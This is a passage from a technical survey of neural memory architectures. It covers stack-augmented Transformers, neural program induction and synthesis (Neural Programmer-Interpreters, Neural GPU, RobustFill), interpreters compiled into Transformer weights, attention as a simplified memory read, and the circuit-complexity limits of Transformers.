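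The order of storage still seems to matter. Replacing the stack with a queue or removing the ability to pop raised perplexity above that of the plain Transformer. But the stack doesn't span nested phrases, so a gain on text is hard to attribute to tracking them.

The 360-million-weight model also did well on standard benchmarks after training on about a trillion tokens. It averaged 44.3 on nine tests, compared with 40.3 for SmolLM2, an open model of the same size. Most of that lead comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, on which it scored 33.6 and SmolLM2 scored 3.2. Without GSM8K, the lead falls from 4.0 points to 0.7. The mathematics result is weak evidence for the architecture because the two models had different training data, and the slightly larger Qwen2.5 scored 33.4 on the same test without a stack.

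*A Transformer with Stack Attention* (Li, White and colleagues, 2024) uses attention over earlier tokens to point to the one on top of the stack. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) tests both of DuSell and Chiang's stack types in small models trained on invented languages.

### Whether text needs a stack

Stacks may bring only small gains because natural text rarely contains the deep nesting they are designed to handle. DuSell and Chiang raised this possibility after their translation experiments, which used sentences of at most 150 characters, since sentences that short may contain little of it. They also suggested that ordinary Transformers may already learn the syntax, or that training may fail to find good settings for the stack. The first two explanations fit together well, because readers lose track of a sentence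 after a few levels of nesting, and a Transformer can handle brackets up to a fixed depth without a stack.

Code and long reasoning look like better cases for a stack. A bracket in a program may close hundreds of lines after it opens, and a proof may contain a subproblem inside a subproblem. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) treats context-free languages as a model of the syntax of both code and natural language, but it also notes that Transformers are already proficient at coding. Unlike the recurrent networks of 2015, they can use attention to look back at the opening bracket, which remains in the context. A Transformer is limited in what it can compute in one pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning gets many passes. The same paper found that repeating a Transformer's layers more times for longer inputs often improved its results on context-free languages without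 adding a stack.

When nesting has to be exactly right, an ordinary stack outside the network can enforce it. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a system for producing JSON, a nested data format. The system keeps a stack of up to 64 entries alongside the language model and blocks any token that would break the structure. Because the rules of JSON are known in advance, the system doesn't need to learn when to push or pop through gradient descent.

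A learned stack is therefore most useful when nesting is deep and nobody can write down the rules. Nesting in prose is usually shallow, and the syntax of code follows rules that are already written down. Long reasoning may meet both conditions, since no grammar specifies when to set a subproblem aside and when to return to it. That makes it the best remaining case for a learned stack, but the gains on text so far come from shallow nesting or from a stack that restarts at every token, so they provide little evidence about whether a learned stack would help with long reasoning.

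## Networks that learn to run programs

A neural network can sort a list in two ways. It can do the sorting itself with its own reads, writes and internal state, as the Neural Turing Machine did. Researchers call this program induction, because the program exists only implicitly in the network's weights and activity. The network can also write a sorting program for an ordinary computer to run, which is called program synthesis.

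Most differentiable computers relied on induction, in which gradients can flow through the whole computation. This means a network can in principle learn a procedure from inputs and outputs without anyone specifying the steps. But the network also has to learn to execute instructions reliably, which any cheap processor can already do.

### Calling programs by name

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a network that works by calling small programs. A single LSTM, the core, runs all of them with the same weights. Each program's embedding, a learned vector that the core receives as input, distinguishes it from the others. A table stores the embeddings, with one row per program, and each row also has a short key for looking the program up.

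At each step the core receives the current program's embedding, up to three whole numbers as arguments, and an encoded view of its surroundings. It outputs a key for the next program to call, the arguments for that call, and the probability that the current program has finished. The machine picks the program whose stored key best matches the output key. When it makes a call, it puts the caller's state and embedding on an ordinary stack, and the called program starts with a blank state. When the finish probability passes 0.5, the machine takes the caller's state off the stack and continues from there.

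For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, which starts in the rightmost column, and the core reads only the four entries under the pointers. The program ADD repeatedly calls ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one place left. If a column adds up to ten or more, ADD1 calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back.

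The trained network added 96 and 125 as follows.

| Column | Digits it sees | Carry it sees | Digit it writes | Calls CARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 and 5 | none | 1 | yes |
| Tens | 9 and 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Hundreds | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

The answer row then holds 221. ADD1 handles only one column at a time, so it does the same job in a long number as in a short one. Reed and de Freitas trained the network on 32 examples of each length up to 20 digits, and it made no errors at any length they tested, up to 3,000 digits.

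Much of this success came from how they laid out the problem. They also trained a plain LSTM that received the digits in matching pairs, starting from the ones column, and had to output each digit of the answer immediately. It worked on numbers of just over 2,000 digits. An LSTM that received the same pairs but had to wait until the end to answer barely got past five digits.

Bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, was harder. Reed and de Freitas trained the network on 1,216 examples with 2 to 20 numbers each, and it could sort lists of up to about 60 numbers. Beyond that, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. The plain LSTM failed on lists longer than 25. On lists of exactly 20 numbers, the program-calling network sorted almost perfectly after eight examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250.

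The core could also learn new programs without forgetting old ones. Reed and de Freitas froze the weights of a network that could already add, sort and turn a camera to face a 3D model of a car. They then trained only two new embeddings, which taught it to find the largest number in a list by sorting the list and moving to the end. It did this perfectly, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change.

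But the network was trained on full execution traces, which list the correct program, arguments and stopping decision at every step, so it never had to discover these procedures. The traces also let it learn the right choices without soft addressing. However, generating them requires a working program.

### Recursion and a guarantee

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) used the same supervision and gave the first proof that a neural program would work on inputs of any length. It kept the architecture and changed the traces. In the original traces, ADD loops over the columns, and the core's state builds up over the whole number. In the new ones, ADD handles one column, moves left and calls itself. Every call starts with a blank state, so the core can't learn behavior that depends on how many columns came before.

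Kant explains that recursion didn't carry over to designs with built-in modules because a recursive program has to call itself, and the modules in those designs were fixed in advance rather than learned.

Cai and colleagues trained both versions to perform bubble sort, using 100 traces of lists with two numbers. The ordinary version sorted only 6.7% of lists with three numbers and none with eight. The recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long. Every loop whose length depended on the input had to become recursive. A version with only one of the three necessary recursive calls sorted 23% of lists with three numbers and none with eight.

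The proof is a form of mathematical induction. Each call to the recursive ADD involves only two neighbouring columns, which can contain a limited number of things. If the network handles each of these cases correctly, it can add numbers of any length, because a long addition is a chain of such cases. Cai and colleagues found a set of 20,181 addition problems that covers every case, and the trained network solved them all. For quicksort, a sorting algorithm, a single list of ten numbers was enough, because the network received only the results of comparisons, not the numbers themselves.

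This is a much stronger result than high accuracy on long inputs, but the check works only if the network sees clean symbols. With photographs of handwritten digits, Cai and colleagues point out, the number of situations to check could be too large to cover or even infinite. They also needed a correct program twice, first to write the traces and then to define the right behaviour during the check, so the trained network was a slower copy of a program they already had. They hoped that later networks would find recursive solutions with less help, which would have been far more useful.

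### Learning from answers alone

In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) tried to train a network without execution traces. They gave it a small set of built-in table operations, such as counting rows, adding up a column and comparing entries with a number. Each training example contained only a question, a table and the answer.

The network runs for four steps, and in each it chooses an operation and a column. To answer "What is the sum of the numbers in column H where column C is greater than 50 and column E is less than 20?", the trained network selects the rows where C is greater than 50, then those where E is less than 20, keeps the rows in both groups, and adds up their entries in H.

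During training, all of these choices are soft. The network applies every operation to every column and mixes the results by weight. With only counting and summing, the numerical answer would be:

answer = α(count)·count + α(sum)·Σ_j α_col(j)·sum(j)

Here α is the weight on an operation, α_col(j) is the weight on column j, and sum(j) is that column's total. Suppose the table has four rows and two columns, with column totals of 100 and 20. If the network puts 0.7 on counting, 0.3 on summing, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the columns, it gets 0.7×4 + 0.3×(0.9×100 + 0.1×20) = 30.4. If the right answer is 4, moving weight from summing to counting reduces the error, so gradient descent moves it that way. Each row also has a weight between 0 and 1, and the network counts rows by adding up these weights, so the choice of rows has a gradient too.

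After training, the network uses only the operation and column with the highest weight, so it writes a program of four instructions, and ordinary code does the arithmetic exactly. The size of the numbers doesn't affect which program it chooses. On an easy version of the task, the Neural Programmer got 100%, while an LSTM got close to 80% with numbers between −10 and 10 but only 30% when the range at test time was −50 to 50.

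Neural Programmer scored 99.1% on invented tables with ten columns, even though more than a third of the question types were new to it. Training was awkward, however, because Neelakantan and colleagues had to adjust two settings separately for different random seeds. Adding random noise to the gradient helped a great deal. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, a 2015 paper that tested this on several designs, reports a gain in every Neural Programmer experiment.

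A year later, in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) applied the design to real questions from WikiTableQuestions. The dataset contains 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, and the system is tested on tables it has not seen. To find the name of the person with the lowest score, for example, the network has to pick the row with the minimum in the "score" column and print the "name" column.

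| System | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Search for likely table entries | 12.7% |
| One Neural Programmer | 34.2% |
| Hand-built parser | 37.1% |
| 15 Neural Programmers combined | 37.7% |

A design from this family came close to the best existing system on a popular test with real data, after training on only about 10,000 examples. An LSTM that read the table as text and wrote out the answer got only 8.9% on the validation questions. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) still described the design as the best of the systems trained on answers alone. This is evidence against the view that such designs could do well only on toy problems, though a system that gets two thirds of its answers wrong isn't of much practical use.

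The 15 networks differed only in their random seeds. A single network answered 34.1% of the validation questions correctly, but for 50.5% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, so training from different seeds evidently produced quite different ways of answering. Neelakantan and colleagues also tried hard choices with reinforcement learning, but the network learned nothing. They suspected that a search through millions of possible programs finds a correct one too rarely to provide a useful signal.

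The Neural Programmer got further on real data than any other design that had to discover its own procedures. It also had the least to discover, because counting and comparing numbers were built in.

### A design that suited the chips

If differentiable computers faded because they ran badly on graphics chips, one that ran well on them should have survived. Kaiser and Sutskever designed such a machine in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). They thought the Neural Turing Machine was slow and hard to train because it took many small steps in sequence. Their Neural GPU instead updates its whole memory at every step.

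The memory is a grid with one row for each input symbol and four cells in each row, and every cell holds 24 numbers. At each step, every cell is updated from the cells around it by the same rule, in simplified form:

s ← u·s + (1 − u)·c

Here s is the cell's old content, c is a new value that the network calculates from the neighbourhood, and u is a gate between 0 and 1. The calculation is a convolution, the standard operation in image-recognition networks, and chip makers had already written very fast code for it. The network has no heads and no addresses, so it has to move information across the grid from cell to cell.

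The Neural GPU runs for as many steps as there are input symbols. Two 20-bit numbers with a sign between them make 41 symbols, so it runs for 41 steps. A machine that does a fixed amount of work per symbol can't do long multiplication by the school method, because that method's work grows with the square of the input's length. The Neural GPU's work does grow with the square, because a longer input gives it both more cells to update and more steps.

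Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The best network then added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in their tests. An LSTM with attention couldn't learn to multiply even 20-bit numbers. The best of 729 networks with a differentiable stack got 88% of additions right at 100 bits and none at 200.

Each Neural GPU result also took 729 training runs, one for each combination of three values for six settings. Many of the networks worked on numbers of 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked on numbers of 2,000 bits. Training also needed a curriculum of gradually longer numbers and a trick in which the network starts with six separate sets of weights and gradually merges them. Without this trick, networks had trouble learning to multiply even the numbers they were trained on.

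In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever looked more closely at how often the model worked. They trained it with about 15 random seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted a run as a success if its error rate was below 1%.

| Numbers per cell | Runs that learned the training data | Runs that worked on much longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 41% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% |
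| 256 | 100% | 53% |

Gradient descent almost always fit larger networks to the training data, but nearly half of these runs found a solution that didn't work on longer inputs. Nobody could tell which ones from the training error alone. Larger networks did help with harder tasks. Using a large enough network and a curriculum that went from base 2 to base 4 to base 10, Price and colleagues trained the model to multiply decimal numbers, which the original team had not managed.

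Price and colleagues also found that the successful networks were less reliable than they looked. Adding 1 to 9,999,999 requires carrying a digit seven times in a row. A test on random numbers will hardly ever include a long carry, since in binary the chance of one that runs for 20 places is about one in a million. When they tested long carries on purpose, most networks failed.

In a test of decimal addition, 94% of 1,121 networks that differed only in their random seeds began to fail more than half the time at carries of between 7 and 9 digits. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would have taken 200 million training runs. Including long carries in the training data helped only up to 20 digits, the length of the training numbers.

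Multiplication had a stranger weakness. One network correctly answered 2 × 2 but gave a long string of nonsense when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded this way. Yet these networks got more than 99% of random 100-digit multiplications right. So they had not learned to multiply in the sense that a pocket calculator can, and the original test, which found no errors at 2,000 bits, could easily have missed this.

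Some of these problems could be fixed. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a version that learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original. All the trained networks worked on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, with less than 1% error, although that error rate could still hide failures on long carries.

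The Neural GPU is a good but imperfect test of the hardware explanation. The number of steps still grew with the input, and Price and colleagues couldn't fit a network with 128 numbers per cell on a 12-gigabyte graphics chip without moving some of the data elsewhere. But it was much more parallel than the Neural Turing Machine, it used operations that graphics chips run efficiently, and within 15 months a version of it trained quickly and reliably. It still didn't become part of leading systems, though Kaiser went on to help design the Transformer, so good hardware fit was not enough. The Neural GPU also had no practical use, since every computer can already multiply, and it had yet to learn an algorithm that people didn't know.

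### The same task done both ways

*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and MIT, compared induction and synthesis directly. It used a task from Excel, whose FlashFill feature completes a column after the user has typed a few entries. If the user turns "January" into "jan" and "February" into "feb", FlashFill should turn "April" into "apr".

The synthesis network reads the examples and writes a program in a small language for editing text. Here the program would take the first three characters and make them lower case. An ordinary interpreter then runs it on the remaining entries. The induction network reads the same examples along with "April" and writes "apr" directly, one letter at a time. Both networks were LSTMs with attention and had almost the same architecture. They were trained on the same data, which came from randomly generated programs.

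Devlin and colleagues tested a synthesis network and an induction network on 205 real spreadsheet tasks. For each task, each network was given four examples and had to get six further entries exactly right. The synthesis network succeeded on 81% of the tasks and the induction network on 53%.

The synthesis network did better mostly because an exact interpreter could be used to catch its mistakes. When it could suggest only one program, the two networks did about equally well. It did better when it could suggest 100, because the system could run each program on the four examples and discard those that gave wrong results. The induction network has no program to run, so nobody can check its method this way, and letting it consider more candidate answers did not help.

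The synthesis network reached 92% accuracy with better attention, 1,000 candidate programs, and early removal of programs that had already produced wrong text. This matched Excel's hand-written system, which Microsoft had developed on the same tasks. When the examples contained typing errors, the network still scored 80%, while Excel's system scored 6%.

The comparison somewhat favours synthesis, because Devlin and colleagues had designed a language that suited the tasks, and about a fifth of the tasks needed one particular function in it. They note that induction would be attractive with a very large collection of real examples, since nobody would have to design a language. Scoring each entry separately, instead of requiring all six to be correct, shrinks the gap to about 10 points. The induction network was an LSTM with attention and no writable memory, so the result is little evidence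 of how a differentiable neural computer would have done. It does show how much a system gains when it can run and check the programs it writes.

### Language models with an interpreter

Large language models removed the need for a special language. They learn Python and other languages from human-written code, and the same model can write programs for sorting, spreadsheets or physics problems. When a task requires an exact result, the model writes code and stops. Software around the model runs the code and inserts the output into the text, and the model continues from there.

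Having the model write code for an interpreter to run also avoids the main difficulties of the 2015 designs. No gradient has to pass through the execution, so the interpreter can make discrete choices and run for a billion steps. Nobody has to produce execution traces, because huge numbers of finished programs are available. If the code fails, the model can read the error message and try again, which is a more flexible version of the check in RobustFill.

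Some of the best recent evidence for letting language models call external tools comes from people working on the alternative, which is to run programs inside the model. Christos Tzamos of the company Percepta, who argues for that alternative, wrote in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (March 2026) that language models could solve research-level mathematics, but that even multiplying two numbers was "nearly impossible unless they rely on external tools". That is too strong for short numbers, but it fits the long history of networks failing at exact arithmetic. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (November 2026) puts circuits into a model's weights and uses calls to Python as a direct baseline. It describes such calls as straightforward wherever the system allows them, and they need no changes to the model.

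The availability of a good substitute, such as a Python interpreter, is a separate explanation from trainability, hardware fit and benchmarks. It left researchers little reason to keep improving networks that did sorting, arithmetic and graph search approximately, and these tasks made up many of the original tests. It doesn't explain why differentiable computers faded as a form of memory, since an interpreter doesn't help a network remember what it read.

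### Computers compiled into Transformers

A Transformer can act as a computer if someone chooses its weights for that purpose. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) derived such weights by hand, without gradient descent, for a Transformer that feeds its output back in as input. They compare the input to a punch card because it contains both the instructions and the memory. With a fixed number of layers, the network keeps track of which instruction comes next, calls functions and jumps to another instruction when a condition holds.

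Percepta took this further in 2026. Its blog, *Field Notes*, lists the work under 11 March and describes it as a computer inside a Transformer that runs "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps". *Loom* (2026), a paper on a related design, gives details of Percepta's network, which is tiny, with seven layers and 36 numbers per token. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language into which programmers can translate C. The network takes a program as input and writes out a growing record of the program's execution.

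Percepta compiled the interpreter into the weights, so the network did not learn it from data. The commentary *The Internalization of Computation* states this explicitly, as does *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post by @austegard.com that checks the company's claims. The network doesn't learn the user's program either, because it receives the program as text.

The speed comes from the lookup method. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier token, so the millionth step needs a million comparisons. Percepta's heads use keys with only two numbers, and @austegard.com explains that the keys for memory addresses lie on a parabola. For example, address a can have the key (2a, −a²), and a lookup of address q can use the query (q, 1). The score is then 2aq − a², which equals q² − (q − a)² and is highest when a = q. For q = 5, address 5 scores 25, while addresses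 4 and 6 score 24. Because the curve bends only one way, the machine can find the highest score by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about as few comparisons as a search tree. The addresses are exact from the start, unlike the Neural Turing Machine's, because the weights don't have to be found by gradient descent.

Later in 2026 several projects put such machinery into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, and others that add parallel processing or a file system to models of the same family. The method in *A CPU Inside an LLM* can increase the model's arithmetic by as little as 0.04% to 0.06%. The paper's reasons for doing this are mostly practical. A compiled model works where security rules forbid running outside code, and it doesn't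 have to pause mid-sentence to wait for a tool, a delay that is inconvenient when one chip is serving many users.

Those advantages are real, but probably for a limited number of users. Compiled machines provide little evidence on the older question of whether networks can learn to run programs, because the difficulty was always finding the weights by training. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes another construction, which builds the program itself into the weights, with a separate group of attention heads for each line of code. This too requires someone to write the program first.

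A more ambitious use would be to compile an interpreter into a model and then train the rest of the model to use it. The Neural Programmer worked somewhat like this, with fixed operations and a learned choice among them. But it learned that choice by mixing all its operations, and it had only a handful of operations and ran for only four steps. An exact interpreter that runs for millions of steps gives almost no useful gradient, since a small change to a program usually changes nothing or breaks it. The model would probably have to learn by trial and error or from examples of working code, as it would to use Python.

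## The Transformer as a simplified memory machine

A Transformer also has an addressable memory, but it doesn't learn where to write. Every token (a word or part of a word) gets its own slot, and later tokens don't change what that slot holds. The model only has to learn what each token stores and what other tokens look up. The memory machines that Collier and Beel trained to translate had learned much the same procedure.

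### From a memory read to attention

The Neural Turing Machine's content lookup uses the contents of each slot twice, first comparing them with a search key to score the match and then returning them as part of a weighted average. Key-value memory networks used separate text for matching and for output, but a designer had to choose that text. The Transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), learns both what to match and what to return.

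In each layer, position i starts with a vector x(i). Three learned matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value:

q(i) = W_Q·x(i),  k(i) = W_K·x(i),  v(i) = W_V·x(i)

The key and the value go into that position's slot. To read, position t compares its query with the key in every slot up to its own, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

s(t, i) = q(t)·k(i) / √d

α(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(s(t, j))

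r(t) = Σ_{i≤t} α(t, i)·v(i)

Here d is the length of a key. This version is for models that generate text from left to right. When a network processes a complete sentence, as in the first half of a translation system, every position can read every slot.

Suppose three slots hold the values 4, 10 and 1, each key has four numbers, and the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). Each score is the dot product of the query and a key, divided by √4, or 2.

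| Slot | Key | Value | Query·key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.117 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.867 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

The read returns 0.117×4 + 0.867×10 + 0.016×1 = 9.15. If the query were twice as long, (4, 4, 0, 0), the second slot would get 98% of the weight and the read would return 9.89. The query's length therefore replaces the strength β, which the Neural Turing Machine's controller had to output separately.

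Dividing by √d addresses a familiar training problem. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. The 2017 model used keys of 64 numbers, so undivided scores would typically be around 8 in magnitude, and a score of 8 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a score of 0. An untrained network would therefore put nearly all its weight on a random slot, and the gradient for the other slots would almost vanish. With the division, the network starts by spreading its weight over many slots and can learn to focus it later, which also suited the Neural Turing Machine.

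Tang and Xie state as a theorem that a Transformer's attention layer is exactly a "stateless" differentiable neural computer. Their proof mistakenly scores a key against the stored values, whereas attention scores a query against separate keys. In the example above, their comparison isn't defined, since a key has four numbers and a value has one.

The result is easy to repair by storing each key and value together as one long vector and searching with the query followed by zeros. The zeros remove the values from the comparison, since (q, 0)·(k, v) = q·k, and the second half of the vector that the read returns is the output of attention. Csordás and Schmidhuber's mask, which hid the unknown part of a slot during a search, did much the same for the differentiable neural computer. The remaining difference is that the older machines compared vectors by cosine similarity, while attention uses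 the dot product.

The theorem holds with that correction, but it is modest, because Tang and Xie define their stateless machine by removing from the differentiable neural computer everything that a Transformer lacks.

### What the Transformer left out

| In the memory machines | In the 2017 Transformer |
|---|---|
| A controller that carries a state from step to step | The same small feedforward network at every position, with no carried state |
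| A learned choice of which slot to write | One slot per token |
| Erasing and freeing slots | Nothing, so the memory grows with the text |
| Shifts to neighbouring slots, or links in order of writing | Position encodings |
| One read after another, for as many steps as the machine runs | One round of reads per layer, with six layers |
| A few read heads | Eight heads in each layer |

Attention alone pays no regard to order. If someone shuffled the earlier slots, the read would return the same average. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position encoding to each token's vector, a pattern of sine and cosine waves whose lengths run from about 6 positions to about 63,000. Waves are convenient because of a school identity:

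sin(ω(p + k)) = sin(ωp)·cos(ωk) + cos(ωp)·sin(ωk)

For a fixed offset k, cos(ωk) and sin(ωk) are constants, so a single matrix turns the encoding of any position p into the encoding of p + k. An attention head can then learn to read the slot three positions back, for example, through an ordinary content lookup.

The Transformer marks position by adding sine and cosine waves to each token's embedding. This is close to an option that Graves and his colleagues rejected in 2014, when they chose a built-in shift over storing each slot's address in its contents. Vaswani and colleagues hoped the waves would help with longer inputs, but the Transformer had trouble with strings longer than those in training, as Graves and his colleagues might have predicted. On translation, learned position encodings did almost as well as the waves.

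A Transformer uses successive layers in place of repeated reads. Each layer computes new keys and values from the output of the layer below, so one lookup can depend on an earlier one. For the question about Joe and the milk, one layer can find that Joe left the milk, and a later layer can use that to find where he was. A six-layer network can make at most six such lookups in a row, however long the story is, whereas a Neural Turing Machine can make another at every step.

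A single attention read returns an average, so it can't retrieve two separate facts without mixing them. Multiple heads address this by making separate reads. The 2017 Transformer divided its 512 dimensions among eight heads of 64 each, which took about as much computation as one full-size head.

*Neural Attention Memory* suggests that the older machines' content lookup was often too weak, so designers added complex extras such as the link matrix, which made the machines impractical outside algorithmic tasks. That is plausible, and separate queries and keys probably did make some of the extras unnecessary. But translation also demanded less of a memory than graph search did, so better lookup may not be the only reason the Transformer needed fewer extras.

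### A thousand tokens in order, or all at once

At each step, the controller of a Neural Turing Machine takes as input what its heads read at the previous step, which depended on where they were pointing and on everything the machine had written by then. A feedforward controller doesn't remove this dependence. As Collier and Beel point out, the machine is still recurrent because its memory contents carry over from one step to the next.

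The machine therefore has to process a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 sequential steps. Each step is a chain of about seven operations (run the controller, look up by content, apply the gate, shift, sharpen, write, read), so the whole text takes about 7,000 operations that must run one after another. The backward pass then goes through them in reverse.

A Transformer in training already has the whole text. The queries, keys and values of a layer depend only on the layer below, so the chip can compute them for all 1,000 positions together. In the compact form that Vaswani and colleagues give, with one row per position:

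Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)·V

For 1,000 tokens, the product QKᵀ holds a million scores. To keep each position from using later ones, the network sets their scores to minus infinity, which leaves 500,500. A layer consists of about seven operations: computing the queries, keys and values, scoring, the softmax, averaging, mixing the heads, and two multiplications in the feedforward network. Six layers therefore take about 42 operations that must run one after another. For 10,000 tokens, the Neural Turing Machine needs 70,000 such operations, while the Transformer still needs about 42.

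Whether a Transformer layer needs less computation than a recurrent layer depends on the length of the input. According to "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations for n tokens with vectors of length d, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of n·d². With d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence. At 1,000 tokens it takes about twice as many, but nearly all of them can run in parallel.

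The Transformer can write to memory in parallel partly because it writes each slot only once. If a write erases something, the result depends on what the slot held before, so the writes have to run in order. The rewritable version of attention in *Neural Attention Memory* had this problem.

The same change also made training steadier. In a recurrent network, an error at token 1,000 has to pass back through 999 steps to reach token 1, while in a Transformer it passes through a single attention read. Each layer also adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which gives the error signal a direct path down through the layers, much as the LSTM's additive state gave it a path through time. Because the Transformer improved both hardware fit and trainability, we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

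The saving applies only when the text already exists, because a Transformer that writes new text has to produce one token at a time, like a recurrent network.

### Translation scores and ancestors

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard translation tasks, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The table gives BLEU scores and the estimated training compute in units of 10^18 arithmetic operations.

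| System | German | French | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network with attention (GNMT) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| Convolutional network (ConvS2S) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Network with many expert subnetworks (MoE) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
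| Transformer, large size | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The base Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips and beat every earlier system at translating English into German, using about a third as much training computation as the rival that used the least. On French, it scored below all the rivals it was compared with. The large model trained for three and a half days and beat the earlier systems in both languages. On French, it used about a fifth as much computation as the rival that used the least.

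Each training compute figure is the training time multiplied by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed. This counts idle time as computation, so a lower figure can reflect less arithmetic, better use of the hardware, or both.

The Transformer's rivals were recurrent or convolutional networks, not differentiable computers, and the best of them already used attention. The result therefore shows that a network with attention could do without recurrence or convolutions. It is not direct evidence against a writable memory, which Collier and Beel tested on translation two years later.

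"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) traces the goal of reducing sequential computation to two convolutional translation models, ConvS2S and ByteNet, and to the Extended Neural GPU, a version of Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU adapted to translation. The number of operations needed to relate two words grows linearly with the distance between them in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet, while attention keeps it constant.

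"Attention Is All You Need" also cites End-to-End Memory Networks, which recur by making repeated passes through a memory instead of stepping through the words. A stack of Transformer layers works in much the same way, except that each layer has its own weights and makes its own memory. The paper uses the term "memory keys and values" for what the decoder reads from the encoder. Its background section doesn't mention the Neural Turing Machine or the differentiable neural computer.

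Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in September 2014, a month before the Neural Turing Machine, so that a translation network wouldn't have to compress a whole sentence into one vector. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, asked Bahdanau how he had thought of it and read out part of the reply in a 2023 lecture, *Stanford CS25*. Bahdanau had first tried cursors that moved along the sentence, which didn't quite work. Then he tried a soft search over all the words, and it worked the first time. This is only one person's recollection, but it matches experience with the memory machines, where moving a head by small shifts was harder to get right than searching by content.

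Researchers noticed early that memory machines and attention models were similar. In 2016, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* described Neural Turing Machines, attention for translation and neural programmers as uses of the same technique. Fleuret's *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation* covers the Neural Turing Machine and translation in one university lecture.

In an October 2022 post, which he collected in *fave tweets wall* on his site, Karpathy went further and called the Transformer "a general-purpose differentiable computer". He gave three reasons: the network is expressive when it runs, gradient descent can optimise it, and its computation is highly parallel. On the *Lex Friedman Podcast* that month, he explained the second by saying that many powerful computers are hard to optimise with methods as simple as gradient descent. Recurrent networks can in principle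 implement any program, but in the lecture he called this "a useless statement to some extent" because they are neither easy to optimise nor efficient.

The Neural Turing Machine was expressive but fell short on the other two standards. The Transformer is nearly the reverse, since its weakness is how much it can compute in one pass.

### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that every problem a Transformer can solve is in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits are networks in which signals flow only forward, and each threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs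 are 1, for some fixed k. The proof uses a stricter, "uniform" version of TC⁰, in which a simple program can generate the circuit for every input length.

Such a Transformer can therefore solve exactly only problems no harder than checking whether a path joins two points in a graph, however many weights it has. If some widely believed conjectures are true, it can't solve many common problems exactly on large enough inputs. These problems include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string, and planning.

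The difficulty is easiest to see in a task where someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and a machine must say where each cup ends up. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a sequential machine can keep track of the current one and update it 1,000 times. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which reduces 1,000 to 500, then 250, and leaves a single one after ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the number of rearrangements, though slowly. Complexity theorists generally expect that no fixed number of layers can handle sequences of every length unless the circuit becomes enormous.

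In practice the limit may be mild. Twenty rounds are enough for a million rearrangements, so a Transformer with dozens of layers could handle very long lists if training found the method. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that the model may easily solve short instances of hard problems.

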